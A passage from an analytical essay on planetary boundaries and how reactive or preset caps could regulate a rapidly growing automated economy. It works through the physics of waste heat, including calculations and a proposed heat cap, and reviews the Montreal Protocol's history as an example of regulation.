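Many of the nine processes may have no global threshold. The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, argued in 2012 that six of them have none, including land use, fresh water, nitrogen and biodiversity. Clearing a forest in one country may ruin that country's rivers without bringing the planet closer to any sudden change. Ecologists still dispute whether tipping points apply to biodiversity worldwide, according to *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene*. José Montoya,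 Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm argued in 2018 that a supposedly safe limit could encourage people to keep destroying nature until they reached it.

Rockström and his colleagues replied that the critics had confused boundaries with tipping points. The 2009 paper had already separated processes with a known global threshold, such as climate, from those in which local damage adds up and leaves the Earth less able to absorb shocks. The boundary marks rising risk in both cases.

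This is a fair defence of the boundaries as a warning system, but a weaker one of using them to set caps. Kaplow and Shavell's rising tax may work better than a cap where harm builds up smoothly, and a global cap can miss local harm. The world is well within its aerosol boundary, yet haze over South Asia stands at 0.32 against a proposed regional limit of 0.25, and Globaïa reports that the haze is weakening the monsoon. An automated economy that concentrated its factories in a few regions could cause many such local harms while staying within every global boundary.

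Another objection is that the boundaries involve value judgements. Evidence can suggest that the danger from carbon dioxide begins somewhere between 350 and 450 ppm, but it cannot settle how much risk people should accept. Setting the limit at the top of that range would allow a rise of 170 ppm above the pre-industrial level, instead of 70 ppm. The 2009 paper that introduced the framework acknowledges that such judgements influence where the boundaries lie, and it uses the cautious end of the range because the damage might be irreversible.

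That choice is easier to defend in a fast-growing economy. If output and environmental pressure both doubled every year, a limit 2.4 times as high would postpone the constraint by only 15 months. Legislators would still have to make the choice openly, since scientists have no mandate to decide how much danger or poverty other people should put up with.

### Dividing a global limit

The climate boundary limits the concentration of carbon dioxide in the whole atmosphere, so a government that wanted to respect it would first have to convert it into a limit on something the government controls. Scientists can translate the concentration into a total amount of emissions. Negotiators then have to decide whether the emissions from making a car count toward the country that built it or the one that bought it. *Environmental footprint family to address local to planetary sustainability* explains that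 footprints, which measure resource use and emissions, can link such activities to the boundaries. Footprints don't determine how much each country may use.

The simplest rule is to give each person an equal share. The nitrogen boundary of 62 million tonnes a year comes to about 7.5 kilograms per person, while current use is about 20. Daniel O'Neill and colleagues divided several boundaries this way in 2018 and found that none of about 150 countries met its people's basic needs within its share. Shares based on past use would disrupt existing businesses less, but would reward whoever had polluted most. A country with a fifth of the world's people and 60% of its emissions would get three times as large an allowance under this rule as under equal shares.

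Forests raise a further problem because countries that cleared theirs centuries ago have little left to protect. Most of the duty to preserve forests would therefore fall on countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, which would expect payment. These forests also lie inside national borders, whereas existing law on the global commons mainly covers areas outside them, such as the high seas, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Earth system stability*. Some scientists and lawyers want to extend that law to "planetary commons", including the atmosphere and the land systems that regulate the Earth. This would require states to give up some control over their territory.

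Fast growth would make the bargaining harder. Suppose two countries use equal amounts of a resource when talks begin, but only one of them automates and starts doubling its use every year. After five years of talks, it accounts for 97% of their combined use. If each country's share of the cap is based on its latest use, that country gains by dragging out the negotiations. Fixing the reference year before the talks start would remove this incentive.

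Shares per person are harder to manipulate because populations change slowly. In an automated economy, they would give most of the rights to countries with many people and few machines, which could rent those rights to the owners of the robots. This might be one of the few ways for those countries to earn an income once their labour had lost its value. The countries with the robots would have an obvious reason to reject per-person shares.

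### Silicon Boundaries

In 2026, Thomä and Caldecott tried to apply the planetary boundaries method to society in the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*. *Silicon Boundaries* defines a Silicon Boundary as the point at which AI and related technologies destabilize society more than their benefits justify. It lists 45 boundaries in nine categories, ranging from shared information and political stability to jobs, health and the environment.

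Thomä and Caldecott suggest screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power as possible control variables, but none has a numerical limit yet. Their diagram has question marks where the climate column has 1.5°C, and they write that they "do not know at what level" the total costs outweigh the benefits. They also accept that computing power is a much less reliable measure of harm than carbon, since its effect depends on what people use it for and how society responds. The same amount of computing could run a hospital's diagnostic system or an addictive app, and a limit on the total would restrict both.

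The Oxford group points out that society could also move these boundaries by improving education or strengthening its institutions. It contrasts this with the climate, where "the physics does not negotiate". The contrast is too sharp, because governments did negotiate the 1.5°C target, and its exact level reflects a judgement about acceptable risk. But climate scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes, while nobody has a comparable estimate of how a unit of computing affects loneliness or trust.

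Thomä and Caldecott still reject a policy of "wait and see", because some of the damage may be irreversible. Meanwhile, one forecast they cite puts spending on data centres at $2.9 trillion for 2025 to 2028, and the owners would have good reason to fight a limit imposed after they had built them. This is a sound argument for starting the research early, but nobody has yet supplied the number a cap would need. Until someone does, a government could more easily defend a rule triggered by the harm itself, such as extra support for workers once unemployment passes an agreed level, than a cap on computing to prevent that harm.

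## Waste heat: a limit that follows from physics

Physics provides most of what is needed to set a cap on waste heat. Nearly all the energy people and machines use eventually becomes heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so we can use industry's energy consumption to estimate how much its waste heat warms the planet. Waste heat currently equals only about 1/6,000 of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. But if energy use doubled every year, waste heat alone would reach the planetary boundary for radiative forcing in less than five years.

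### How the Earth sheds heat

A coal-fired power station turns about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity and releases the rest as heat. An electric drill turns most of that electricity into motion, which friction turns into heat. A computer turns its electricity directly into heat. The exceptions are small, such as lamplight that escapes into space and energy that stays in aluminium until the metal corrodes. More efficient machines do more work with each unit of energy, but that energy still ends up as heat.

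Warm objects radiate more than cool ones. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power E that an ideal surface radiates from each square metre:

E = σT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero, which is −273°C) and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Because of the fourth power, a 1% rise in T increases the radiation by about 4%.

The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over its whole surface, and radiates nearly as much. If machines add Q watts per square metre, the planet warms until its radiation has risen to match. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work this out for a planet whose atmosphere and reflectivity stay the same. With the Earth's present average of 288 K, or 15°C, the new surface temperature is

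T = 288 × (1 + Q/238)^(1/4)

By this calculation, small amounts of heat cause 0.3°C of warming per watt per square metre. The real figure is probably higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The usual central estimate of 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide implies about 0.8°C per watt per square metre once the oceans have finished warming.

### The heat budget

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the world's energy use at 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). That averages 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts, which is 0.04 W/m² when spread over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres. *The Physics of Sustainability* (2025) puts the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior at around 10 terawatts, so machines already give off about twice as much heat as the Earth's interior does.

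The planetary boundary for radiative forcing is 1 W/m², or 510 terawatts over the Earth's whole surface. Waste heat alone would reach this level at about 25 times present energy use, or after 4.7 doublings. The table shows how soon energy use would reach this and other levels. Its warming figures exclude feedbacks.

| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat, W/m² | Warming | Years if use doubles every 30 years | Every 2 years | Every year |
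|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.1°C | 100 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 25 times | 1 | 0.3°C | 140 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 520 times | 20 | 6°C | 270 | 18 | 9 |
| 4,400 times | 170 | 42°C | 360 | 24 | 12 |
| 11,000 times | 430 | 85°C | 400 | 27 | 13 |

A real machine economy would start more slowly. In Binder's model, electricity output takes 6.6 years to double twice. If all energy use followed the same path and then doubled every one to two years, waste heat would reach 1 W/m² after nine to twelve years instead of five.

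A regulator who relied on measured temperatures would be warned very late, because the ocean takes time to warm. Suppose that only its top 100 metres absorb heat. If energy use doubled every 30 years, the Earth would have warmed by about 0.7°C when waste heat reached 1 W/m². If energy use doubled every year, most of the eventual 0.8°C of warming would still be to come at that point. The Earth would have warmed by only 0.13°C, about as much as the natural swing between El Niño and La Niña can change a year's average temperature.

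Energy statistics are a better gauge, since they show the heat before the planet responds to it. Reactive regulation also has an advantage with waste heat, because a machine stops adding heat as soon as somebody switches it off, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. That advantage is much smaller if the machines are running hospitals and growing food than if they are making luxuries.

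### How much room is left

Greenhouse gases have already exceeded the 1 W/m² allowance. Human-caused forcing grew by 14%, or about 0.4 W/m², between 2019 and 2025, according to IGCC, a yearly update of climate indicators by an international group of researchers. At that pace, forcing increases every eight months by an amount equal to all the world's waste heat. A strict reading of the boundary would therefore leave no room for even today's waste heat.

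A government could give waste heat a separate allowance, but this would add another 1 W/m² to a forcing that is already three times too high. Alternatively, it could require industry to remove enough carbon dioxide from the air to offset the heat before releasing it. By the formula for carbon dioxide's effect, lowering the concentration from 426 ppm to 350 would cut forcing by about 1 W/m², enough to offset 510 terawatts of waste heat. Industry would have to remove at least 600 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and probably far more, because the oceans would release some of what they have absorbed. Removing that much is not feasible for the present economy but might be for one 25 times as large.

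A heat cap can be fairly strict without making people poor. Binder thinks a rich world would need output to grow roughly tenfold at a minimum, which would produce 200 terawatts of heat, or 0.4 W/m², if energy use per unit of output stayed the same. Whether that fits under the cap depends on the cap's safety margin. If energy use doubles every year, a one-year delay in measuring and complying lowers the cap from 510 terawatts to 255, nearly 13 times present use. A two-year delay lowers it to 128, a little over six times present use, and Binder's rich world no longer fits without more efficient machines. Faster compliance would therefore allow a higher standard of living under the same safety limit.

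The energy budget also has to meet people's needs, because an economy that used most of its 255 terawatts to build more factories could reach the cap while many people remained poor.

### Solar power and reflected sunlight

Fossil and nuclear fuels add heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the ground or in atomic nuclei. Fusion would do the same, and its fuel would not run out soon enough to limit the heat. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater could supply the world's present energy use for 25 billion years.

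Solar power is different, because the sunlight would have reached the Earth anyway. When a panel in a desert powers a factory in a city, it mostly moves heat from one place to the other. Wind and hydroelectric power similarly draw on energy that would soon have turned into heat anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe".

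Solar panels add some heat because they are dark and absorb some light that the ground would have reflected back into space. Balbi and Lingam count only this extra absorption as added heat. In their simplest case, the planet reflects 30% of its sunlight, and perfectly black panels turn all the sunlight they receive into useful power. The added heat is then 30% of the power produced, compared with at least 100% for a reactor.

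Real panels do worse, because they turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity and so need more area. The heat added per unit of electricity is roughly

(ground reflectivity − panel reflectivity) / panel efficiency

A panel that reflects 5% of the light and converts 20% of it to electricity adds 1.5 units of heat per unit of electricity over pale desert that reflects 35%, and 0.75 over grassland that reflects 20%. The figure would be lower still over dark forest, but building there would mean clearing the forest. These figures are somewhat too high, because clouds and haze would have kept some of the light reflected by the ground from escaping to space. A coal or nuclear plant releases about three units of heat per unit of electricity, counting the losses at the plant and the electricity itself.

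An allowance of 510 terawatts of heat would permit about 170 terawatts of electricity from nuclear plants, 340 from solar panels in deserts or 680 from solar panels on grassland. At sunny sites, which average about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night, the desert panels would cover 8.5 million square kilometres, nearly the area of the Sahara. The grassland panels would cover 17 million square kilometres, over a tenth of the world's land. A heat cap would therefore need to be combined with a cap on land use, as would a cap on carbon dioxide.

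### Moving industry off the planet

Factories and data centres in orbit would radiate their heat straight into space, which would keep it out of the Earth's heat budget provided that their products were information or stayed in orbit. Power beamed down from a satellite would end up as heat on the ground, and all of it would be new heat, since the sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth. Bringing heavy goods down from orbit would also add heat. A kilogram of steel in low orbit carries about 30 megajoules of energy from its speed alone, more than it takes to make the steel, and nearly all of that energy turns into heat on the way down.

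Computing is the best candidate for moving to orbit, because its product weighs nothing. Zhu and Zhu describe orbit as a "thermal quarantine zone" but warn that heat can escape into a vacuum only by radiation. A data centre using one gigawatt would need just over a square kilometre of two-sided radiator panels at 27°C. Zhu and Zhu add that an orbiting data centre must run long enough to make up for the heat of its launch.

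That second condition looks fairly easy to meet. If a rocket burned ten tonnes of methane for every tonne it delivered to orbit, the launch would release about 500 gigajoules per tonne delivered. Equipment drawing 100 kilowatts per tonne would give off as much heat in two months. Zhu and Zhu (2026) nevertheless conclude in a sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, that poor cooling and launch heat rule out orbital computing on a useful scale. They give no calculation, and cost and engineering seem more likely obstacles than launch heat.

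### What happens if growth never stops

Several papers calculate how long energy use could grow before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Balbi and Lingam assume that energy use grows at a constant rate from its level around 1800 and that all of it becomes waste heat. Their first threshold is 6°C of warming, which one ecological simulation found might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. The second is 42°C of warming, at which so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could lose its water to space. If energy use grows by 1% a year, the Earth becomes uninhabitable in less than a thousand years.

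To check their deliberately simple model, Balbi and Lingam apply it to industrial regions that a detailed climate simulation had examined for 2100. Their formula gives 0.36 to 1.8°C of warming, compared with 0.44 to 0.54°C in the simulation. Large errors in the inputs hardly change the projected dates, because growth is exponential. For example, cutting the heat from each unit of output to a tenth would allow only 3.3 more doublings of output.

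Nachtrieb and Smith set their "Kelvin Limit" at the temperature at which water boils. They calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth to this temperature in about 1,000 years if energy use grows 1% a year, and in 67 years if it grows 15% a year, roughly the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. Boiling is far beyond any safe level, so the limit is no basis for a cap. The 67-year figure also applies only if all energy use grows as fast as AI's. AI used only 1.5% of world electricity in 2024, and if its use alone kept growing at 15%, reaching the limit would take about 40 years longer. However, their equations start from 255 K, the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect, and starting from the actual 288 K would shorten the 67 years to 62. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, and he and Nachtrieb call solar collection in space "the obvious next step".

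The physicist Thomas Murphy calculates that waste heat would bring Earth to boiling in a little over 400 years if energy use grew tenfold every century, according to UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits*. Murphy says this shows that such growth has to end and is not a prediction. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, builds on this calculation and estimates that a superintelligent AI could push growth to a thermodynamic limit within about 26 years of its invention. The table gives about the same time to boiling for a two-year doubling time.

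Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, ask what the heat would do to the economy on the way there. In their model, production gives off heat, the heat raises the temperature, and higher temperatures reduce both output and the growth of productivity. Productivity would grow by 1.9% a year without damage. The result depends on how fast companies learn to produce more with less heat:

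| Yearly improvement in output per unit of heat | Output lost by 2100 | By 2200 | By 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 39% | 86% |
| 0.4% (recent trend) | 0.7% | 19% | 67% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 3% | 19% |

If the improvement outpaces productivity growth, the temperature does not rise. If it is slower, economic growth eventually falls to the rate of improvement. Curtis and Lugauer caution that their model may be too pessimistic because people in it never change how much they save or invest in response to the heat. The model also leaves out tipping points, which could make the outcome worse.

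Curtis and Lugauer's model produces too much warming for the waste heat they report. They put current waste heat at about 0.1 W/m², and their energy use grows by 1.5% a year. At that rate, waste heat would reach about 0.3 W/m² by 2100 and add less than 0.1°C, but the model warms by 1 to 2°C. A likely cause is that the temperature equation has no greenhouse effect. Sunlight alone would give 255 K in this equation, and they adjust the waste-heat term to reach today's 288 K. The loss figures are therefore unreliable, but the conclusion about long-run growth does not depend on them.

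They also find that ordinary discounting makes these losses unimportant today because they lie centuries ahead. This would not hold in a fast-growing economy, where the losses would come much sooner. At 1.5% growth a year, energy use increases about 14-fold from 2022 to 2200. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the same increase in under four years.

### Why the published figures differ

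Most estimates of present waste heat agree. Balbi and Lingam get 0.04 W/m² from energy use in 2022, and Naudé gets 0.03 W/m² from a slightly lower total. Curtis and Lugauer take a figure of 0.1 W/m² from earlier work. Over the whole Earth, that would amount to 51 terawatts, two and a half times all the energy people use. Averaging human energy use over land alone would give 0.13 W/m², so a different choice of area may explain the gap.

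*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems*, a review by Li, Varquez and colleagues (2026), shows that waste heat per square metre depends heavily on the area over which it is averaged. An 1878 estimate, based mainly on coal consumption, works out at about 12 W/m² for London. Dense city centres now give off several hundred W/m². The global average is much lower, at 0.04 W/m², because cities cover so little of the planet.

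Estimates also differ in what they count. Li and colleagues include people's body heat, which makes sense in a city, but worldwide it adds no new heat because the energy in food came from recent sunlight. Energy statistics that include wind and solar power have a similar problem. Nachtrieb and Smith's rows for coal, oil, gas and uranium add up to only 450 of their 633 exajoules. They do not itemize the rest, but some of it is presumably renewable energy that adds little heat. The 20 terawatts in the budget above is therefore probably slightly too high, and the time left a little longer.

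### The 6.5-year countdown

In Part II, Zhu and Zhu argue that the heat from AI should become a tenth planetary boundary and that the world will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years. They assume the world is 0.3°C short of 1.5°C of warming and estimate that warming the climate system by one degree takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, which leaves a margin of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. The Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy that arrives from the Sun and the energy that leaves, is 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. They divide the margin by this rate to get 6.5 years.

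The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of the energy imbalance is solar energy that greenhouse gases keep from escaping, not waste heat from machines as the paper's wording suggests. Zhu and Zhu make this distinction in a later paper, *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026). They put direct waste heat at 6.0 × 10²⁰ joules a year, one thirty-sixth of the imbalance, and accept that eliminating it would hardly change the outcome. At that rate, waste heat would take about 240 years to use up the margin, even if none of it escaped into space.

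AI accounts for very little of it. In Part II's worst scenario, heat from computing shortens the countdown to between four and five years. That would require computing to use, on average over those years, ten to twenty times as much energy as the whole world uses now.

The world may well pass 1.5°C sooner than Zhu and Zhu expect. Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025, and Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) projects that it will exceed 1.5°C in about four years. The causes are greenhouse gases and the loss of cooling haze, and a cap on AI's heat would do nothing about either. The evidence also does not support Zhu and Zhu's claim that crossing 1.5°C makes collapse certain. The risks rise with temperature, and nobody has found a single global threshold at 1.5°C.

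The countdown would be more realistic in an automated economy. If today's waste heat doubled every year and the Earth retained all of it, the heat would use up Zhu and Zhu's margin in a little over seven years, even without greenhouse gases. It would actually take somewhat longer, because a warmer planet radiates more. Even then, a tenth boundary would be unnecessary, because the existing limit on forcing can cover heat from a reactor as well as heat trapped by carbon dioxide.

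In the first paper, Zhu and Zhu make a more useful proposal, which is to limit the heat that AI gives off instead of its abilities. Inspectors can at least measure heat, although a small, efficient system could still be dangerous for other reasons.

### Writing a heat cap

A heat cap would limit the average rate, in terawatts, at which industry adds heat to the Earth. It would have to cover all the heat from fossil and nuclear fuels, the extra sunlight that solar panels absorb, and any power beamed down from space. It would exclude wind and hydroelectric power. Geothermal plants would count to the extent that they bring heat up faster than it would rise naturally.

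Legislators can use physics to calculate how much warming each terawatt adds, but they still have to decide how much warming to accept. Nothing sudden happens at 510 terawatts, so a rising charge like Kaplow and Shavell's could work as well as a fixed cap. A trigger rule could take effect at a lower level. For example, governments might agree to stop issuing permits for new fuel-burning plants and reactors once waste heat reached 100 terawatts, five times the present level, and to resume only after checking that their meters worked.

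Officials could track waste heat without metering every machine. Practically all the energy in fuel ends up as heat, so they could count fuel where it enters the economy, at mines, wells, import terminals and reactors. For solar farms, satellites could measure the area of the panels and how much darker they are than the ground they cover. Reports would have to arrive at least monthly, because when energy use doubles every year, a year-old figure is only half the current one.

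The total would be difficult to check independently. Satellites can measure the whole planet's energy imbalance, but waste heat is only a small part of it, and changes in clouds, haze and greenhouse gases would hide a moderate amount of cheating. Li and colleagues rank waste heat among the least certain parts of the energy balance even in cities, where it is most concentrated. Inspectors would have to rely mainly on fuel records and satellite images of individual plants.

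A global cap would also need regional limits. If an industrial zone the size of Texas used a tenth of the 510 terawatts, it would give off about 73 W/m², six times the figure for Victorian London. Li and colleagues report that in model studies the effect of such heat on air temperature can differ tenfold depending on where it is released, so regional limits would have to account for local conditions. They also describe a feedback in which hotter cities use more air conditioning, which heats them further.

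The easiest way to evade the cap would be to use fuel that is never sold. Today, most of the fuel that companies burn appears in sales and tax records. An automated company could mine its own uranium, build its own reactor and power its own factories without buying or selling fuel or electricity. Inspectors would then have to find the plant itself by its cooling water, its warm buildings or the materials used to build it. A country outside the agreement could host such plants openly, and their heat would still warm the whole planet.

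Companies could also exploit the definitions. A nuclear operator who reported electricity instead of heat would hide two-thirds of the total. A solar farm's owner could exaggerate how dark the ground was before the panels arrived. Credits would be even harder to police. Zhu and Zhu want to weigh AI's heat against the waste it eliminates elsewhere, but nobody can measure the fuel that a badly run shipping line would have burned. Companies might also seek credit for reflecting sunlight with white roofs or particles in the upper atmosphere. This could cool the planet, but to offset waste heat that doubled every year, the reflection would also have to double every year, and the heat would return if anyone stopped maintaining it. A cap on added heat that allowed no deductions would forbid some harmless growth but would be much easier to enforce.

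## The ozone layer: harm detected first, production limits afterwards

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best evidence that reactive regulation can work for a planetary problem. Governments limited the chemicals that destroy ozone after scientists found a hole in the layer, and the damage is now slowly healing. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. However, the treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and the delay was tolerable largely because output of the main chemicals happened to stop growing in the meantime.

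### Thirteen years from warning to treaty

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it lies between 15 and 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are manufactured gases that companies once used in spray cans, refrigerators, insulating foam and solvents. They were popular because they do not burn and react with very little. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out the drawback. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the ozone layer, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

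Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom again, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Nobody had measured any loss of ozone at that point, but combined output of the two main CFCs had risen by about 13% a year between 1960 and 1974, to about 800,000 tonnes a year. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (2025), a history from an environmental policy institute, charts the effects of Molina and Rowland's warning, their call for a boycott and the treaty itself. Many Americans gave up spray cans, which accounted for about half of the country's CFC use, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway introduced similar bans. By 1982 world output of the two main CFCs had dropped by about a quarter. It then rose again as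 industry used more of them for foam and cooling, and by 1987 it was back near its 1974 level.

In 1980 the European Community capped production capacity for the two main CFCs, but producers had so much idle capacity that they could raise output considerably without breaking the rule.

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on production. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. An American satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software marked such low readings as possible errors and scientists were still checking them. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987.

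| Step | Year | Years since the warning | Growth by then if output had doubled every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's warning | 1974 | 0 | none |
| US ban on most CFC spray cans | 1978 | 4 | 16 times |
| Scientists report the Antarctic hole | 1985 | 11 | 2,048 times |
| Governments sign the Montreal Protocol | 1987 | 13 | 8,192 times |
| First limits take effect | 1989 | 15 | 32,768 times |
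| Rich countries end nearly all CFC production | 1996 | 22 | 4.2 million times |

Thirteen doublings would have raised output to more than 6 billion tonnes a year, well above world cement production, so something else would have stopped the growth long before then. Even at the industry's old growth rate, output would have been about five times as large by 1987. Spray-can users and a few national governments prevented that, which gave the negotiators more time.

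The response delay starts when instruments could first have detected the harm. Counting the whole 13 years as a slow reaction is a little unfair, because the 1974 warning was a prediction. By about 1980, anyone looking for a decline could have found one in the Antarctic measurements. CFC output peaked around 1988, so the delay was about eight years. An industry that doubled every year would have grown 256-fold in that time.

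After the British scientists published, governments took a little over two years to agree on the Montreal Protocol and another two to bring in the first limits. That is fast for diplomacy, but output that doubled every year would still have grown about 17-fold in that time. Governments could move this quickly because chemists had already spent a decade on the theory and the Vienna Convention had brought the negotiators together. The best example of successful reaction therefore relied on a good deal of precaution. Governments even signed the protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole, while research flights over Antarctica were collecting the decisive measurements that same month.

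### The world without a treaty

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer…*, simulated a world without limits on ozone-depleting substances, in which production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Ozone holes, which now open over Antarctica each spring, lasted all year over both poles. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer at the middle northern latitudes, where much of the world's population lives.

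Some of the loss was sudden. In the lower part of the ozone layer over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero by 2058. Changes in atmospheric circulation had cooled the air there enough for the same kind of reactions that create the Antarctic ozone hole. Somebody monitoring only that region would have seen nothing wrong for decades before the collapse.

An automated economy could produce the same amount of pollution much sooner. At 3% annual growth, companies would produce a total of about 56 times their 1987 CFC output between 1987 and 2020, and about 300 times that output by 2065. If production doubled every year, they would reach those totals in just over five years and in under eight. The gap between moderate and catastrophic ozone loss would shrink from 45 years to about two and a half. CFCs also take several years to reach the ozone layer in quantity,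 so most of the damage would happen after the factories closed.

The simulation probably overstates what this particular treaty achieved. Its 3% growth rate is modest by the standards of the 1960s, but it is unlikely that every government would have let production grow for another 80 years while people sunburned in minutes. Some would have banned CFCs on their own, as the United States had begun to do. The simulation shows the harm from never acting, and acting ten or twenty years later would have led to less harm than that but more than actually occurred. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not thought the protocol would work as well as it has.

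### How the treaty limits production

Although it began as a reaction, the Montreal Protocol works much like a preset cap. It gives each member country a yearly limit on production and another on consumption, which the treaty defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports

A limit on production alone would have let a country without CFC factories import as much as it liked. The limits apply to groups of related substances, and the treaty weights each tonne by how much ozone it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam. Companies could therefore cut whichever CFC was cheapest to replace. Officials had to watch a few dozen chemical plants and the ports instead of hundreds of millions of refrigerators.

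The treaty set its limits years ahead. Rich countries had to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by a fifth from 1993 and halve it from 1998. Because the reference year came before the signing, nobody could get a larger allowance by producing more during the talks. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year. In a slow-growing country, the extra time mattered more than this ceiling. But if consumption doubled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in ten years unless the ceiling stopped it, so only the ceiling would effectively limit it.

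Halving production would have been far too little, and a short calculation shows why. If emissions grow steadily at a rate g and the gas survives in the air for τ years on average, the amount in the air stops rising only when emissions fall to the fraction

1 / (1 + gτ)

of their present level. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years. After long growth at 3% a year, industry would have to cut its emissions by 60% to keep the concentration from rising further. After growth at 13% it would have to cut them by 86%, and after yearly doubling by 97%. Even these cuts would only hold the concentration at its peak. Faster growth therefore requires a deeper cut as well as an earlier one, because most of the gas is recent and little of it has had time to break down.

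Governments corrected the mistake within a few years. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries up to 1996. The Copenhagen revision was the first under which projections showed ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine declining in the long run. The treaty makes this kind of tightening unusually easy. Members must pass an amendment to control a new substance, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. But they can tighten the schedule for a substance already on the list through an adjustment, which takes effect for every member about six months after formal notice. If they can't reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries. Scientific panels review the evidence at least every four years, which gives members a regular occasion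 to act.

An automated economy that doubled every year would need a shorter cycle than the Montreal Protocol's four-yearly reviews, because it would grow sixteenfold between them. It would grow 41% even during the six months' notice before a tighter cap takes effect. The principle is still useful, because governments could agree in advance who may tighten a cap and by what vote, and then tighten it without ratifying a new treaty each time.

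Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out of the treaty. From 1990 they could not import the listed substances from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export the substances to non-members. A country outside the treaty would have lost its suppliers and customers as more of its trading partners joined. Poorer countries had less reason to accept limits because rich countries had mostly caused the problem. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries for the extra cost of switching to substitutes. The Ozone Secretariat reports that members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

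The treaty also contains a few strictly preset limits. In 1992 members added restrictions on a family of bromine compounds that hardly anyone used, to keep companies from adopting them as replacements for CFCs. This took little effort because there was no industry to object, and few people have heard of it because nothing went wrong.

Many manufacturers switched from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, nearly three decades after the original treaty, governments agreed to reduce HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, estimates that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. A cap on one kind of harm can push a fast-growing industry into causing another, and if that industry doubled every year, there would be no time to deal with the harms one by one.

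### The CFC-11 breach

By 2010 the treaty had banned nearly all CFC-11 production worldwide. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk as the stock ran down. Scientists can check this from the air alone. If S is the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, yearly emissions are

E = dS/dt + S/τ

where the first term on the right is the measured change in that amount and the second is the amount that breaks down each year. From about 2013 the concentration was falling too slowly, so somebody had to be releasing more of the gas. In May 2018 an international team published the finding and concluded that new, unreported production was the likely cause.

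Global measurements could not show where the extra CFC-11 came from. In 2019, researchers compared wind records with spikes in readings at stations in South Korea and Japan, which are downwind of eastern China. They traced a large part of the increase to that region, where campaigners had already found foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The rest was harder to place, as many industrial regions have few stations nearby. The Chinese government had meanwhile begun inspecting factories and closing illegal plants. Axios' *UN report* (2023), on the scientific assessment published that year, says that the rogue emissions came mainly from factories in northeastern China and had declined significantly since 2018.

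Detecting and publishing the breach took about five years, and bringing emissions down took roughly another year. This is a good result for a treaty with no inspectors of its own. In the year the breach became public, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2018) reported that the ozone layer had already started to recover. Some of the illegal gas remains in building foam and will leak out for decades.

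The same delays would be much more dangerous with faster growth. A hidden industry that doubled every year would be 32 times its original size after five years. Instruments would detect it sooner, because larger leaks are easier to measure. But tracing the source and closing the plants would still take time, and the industry could double again if that took a year.

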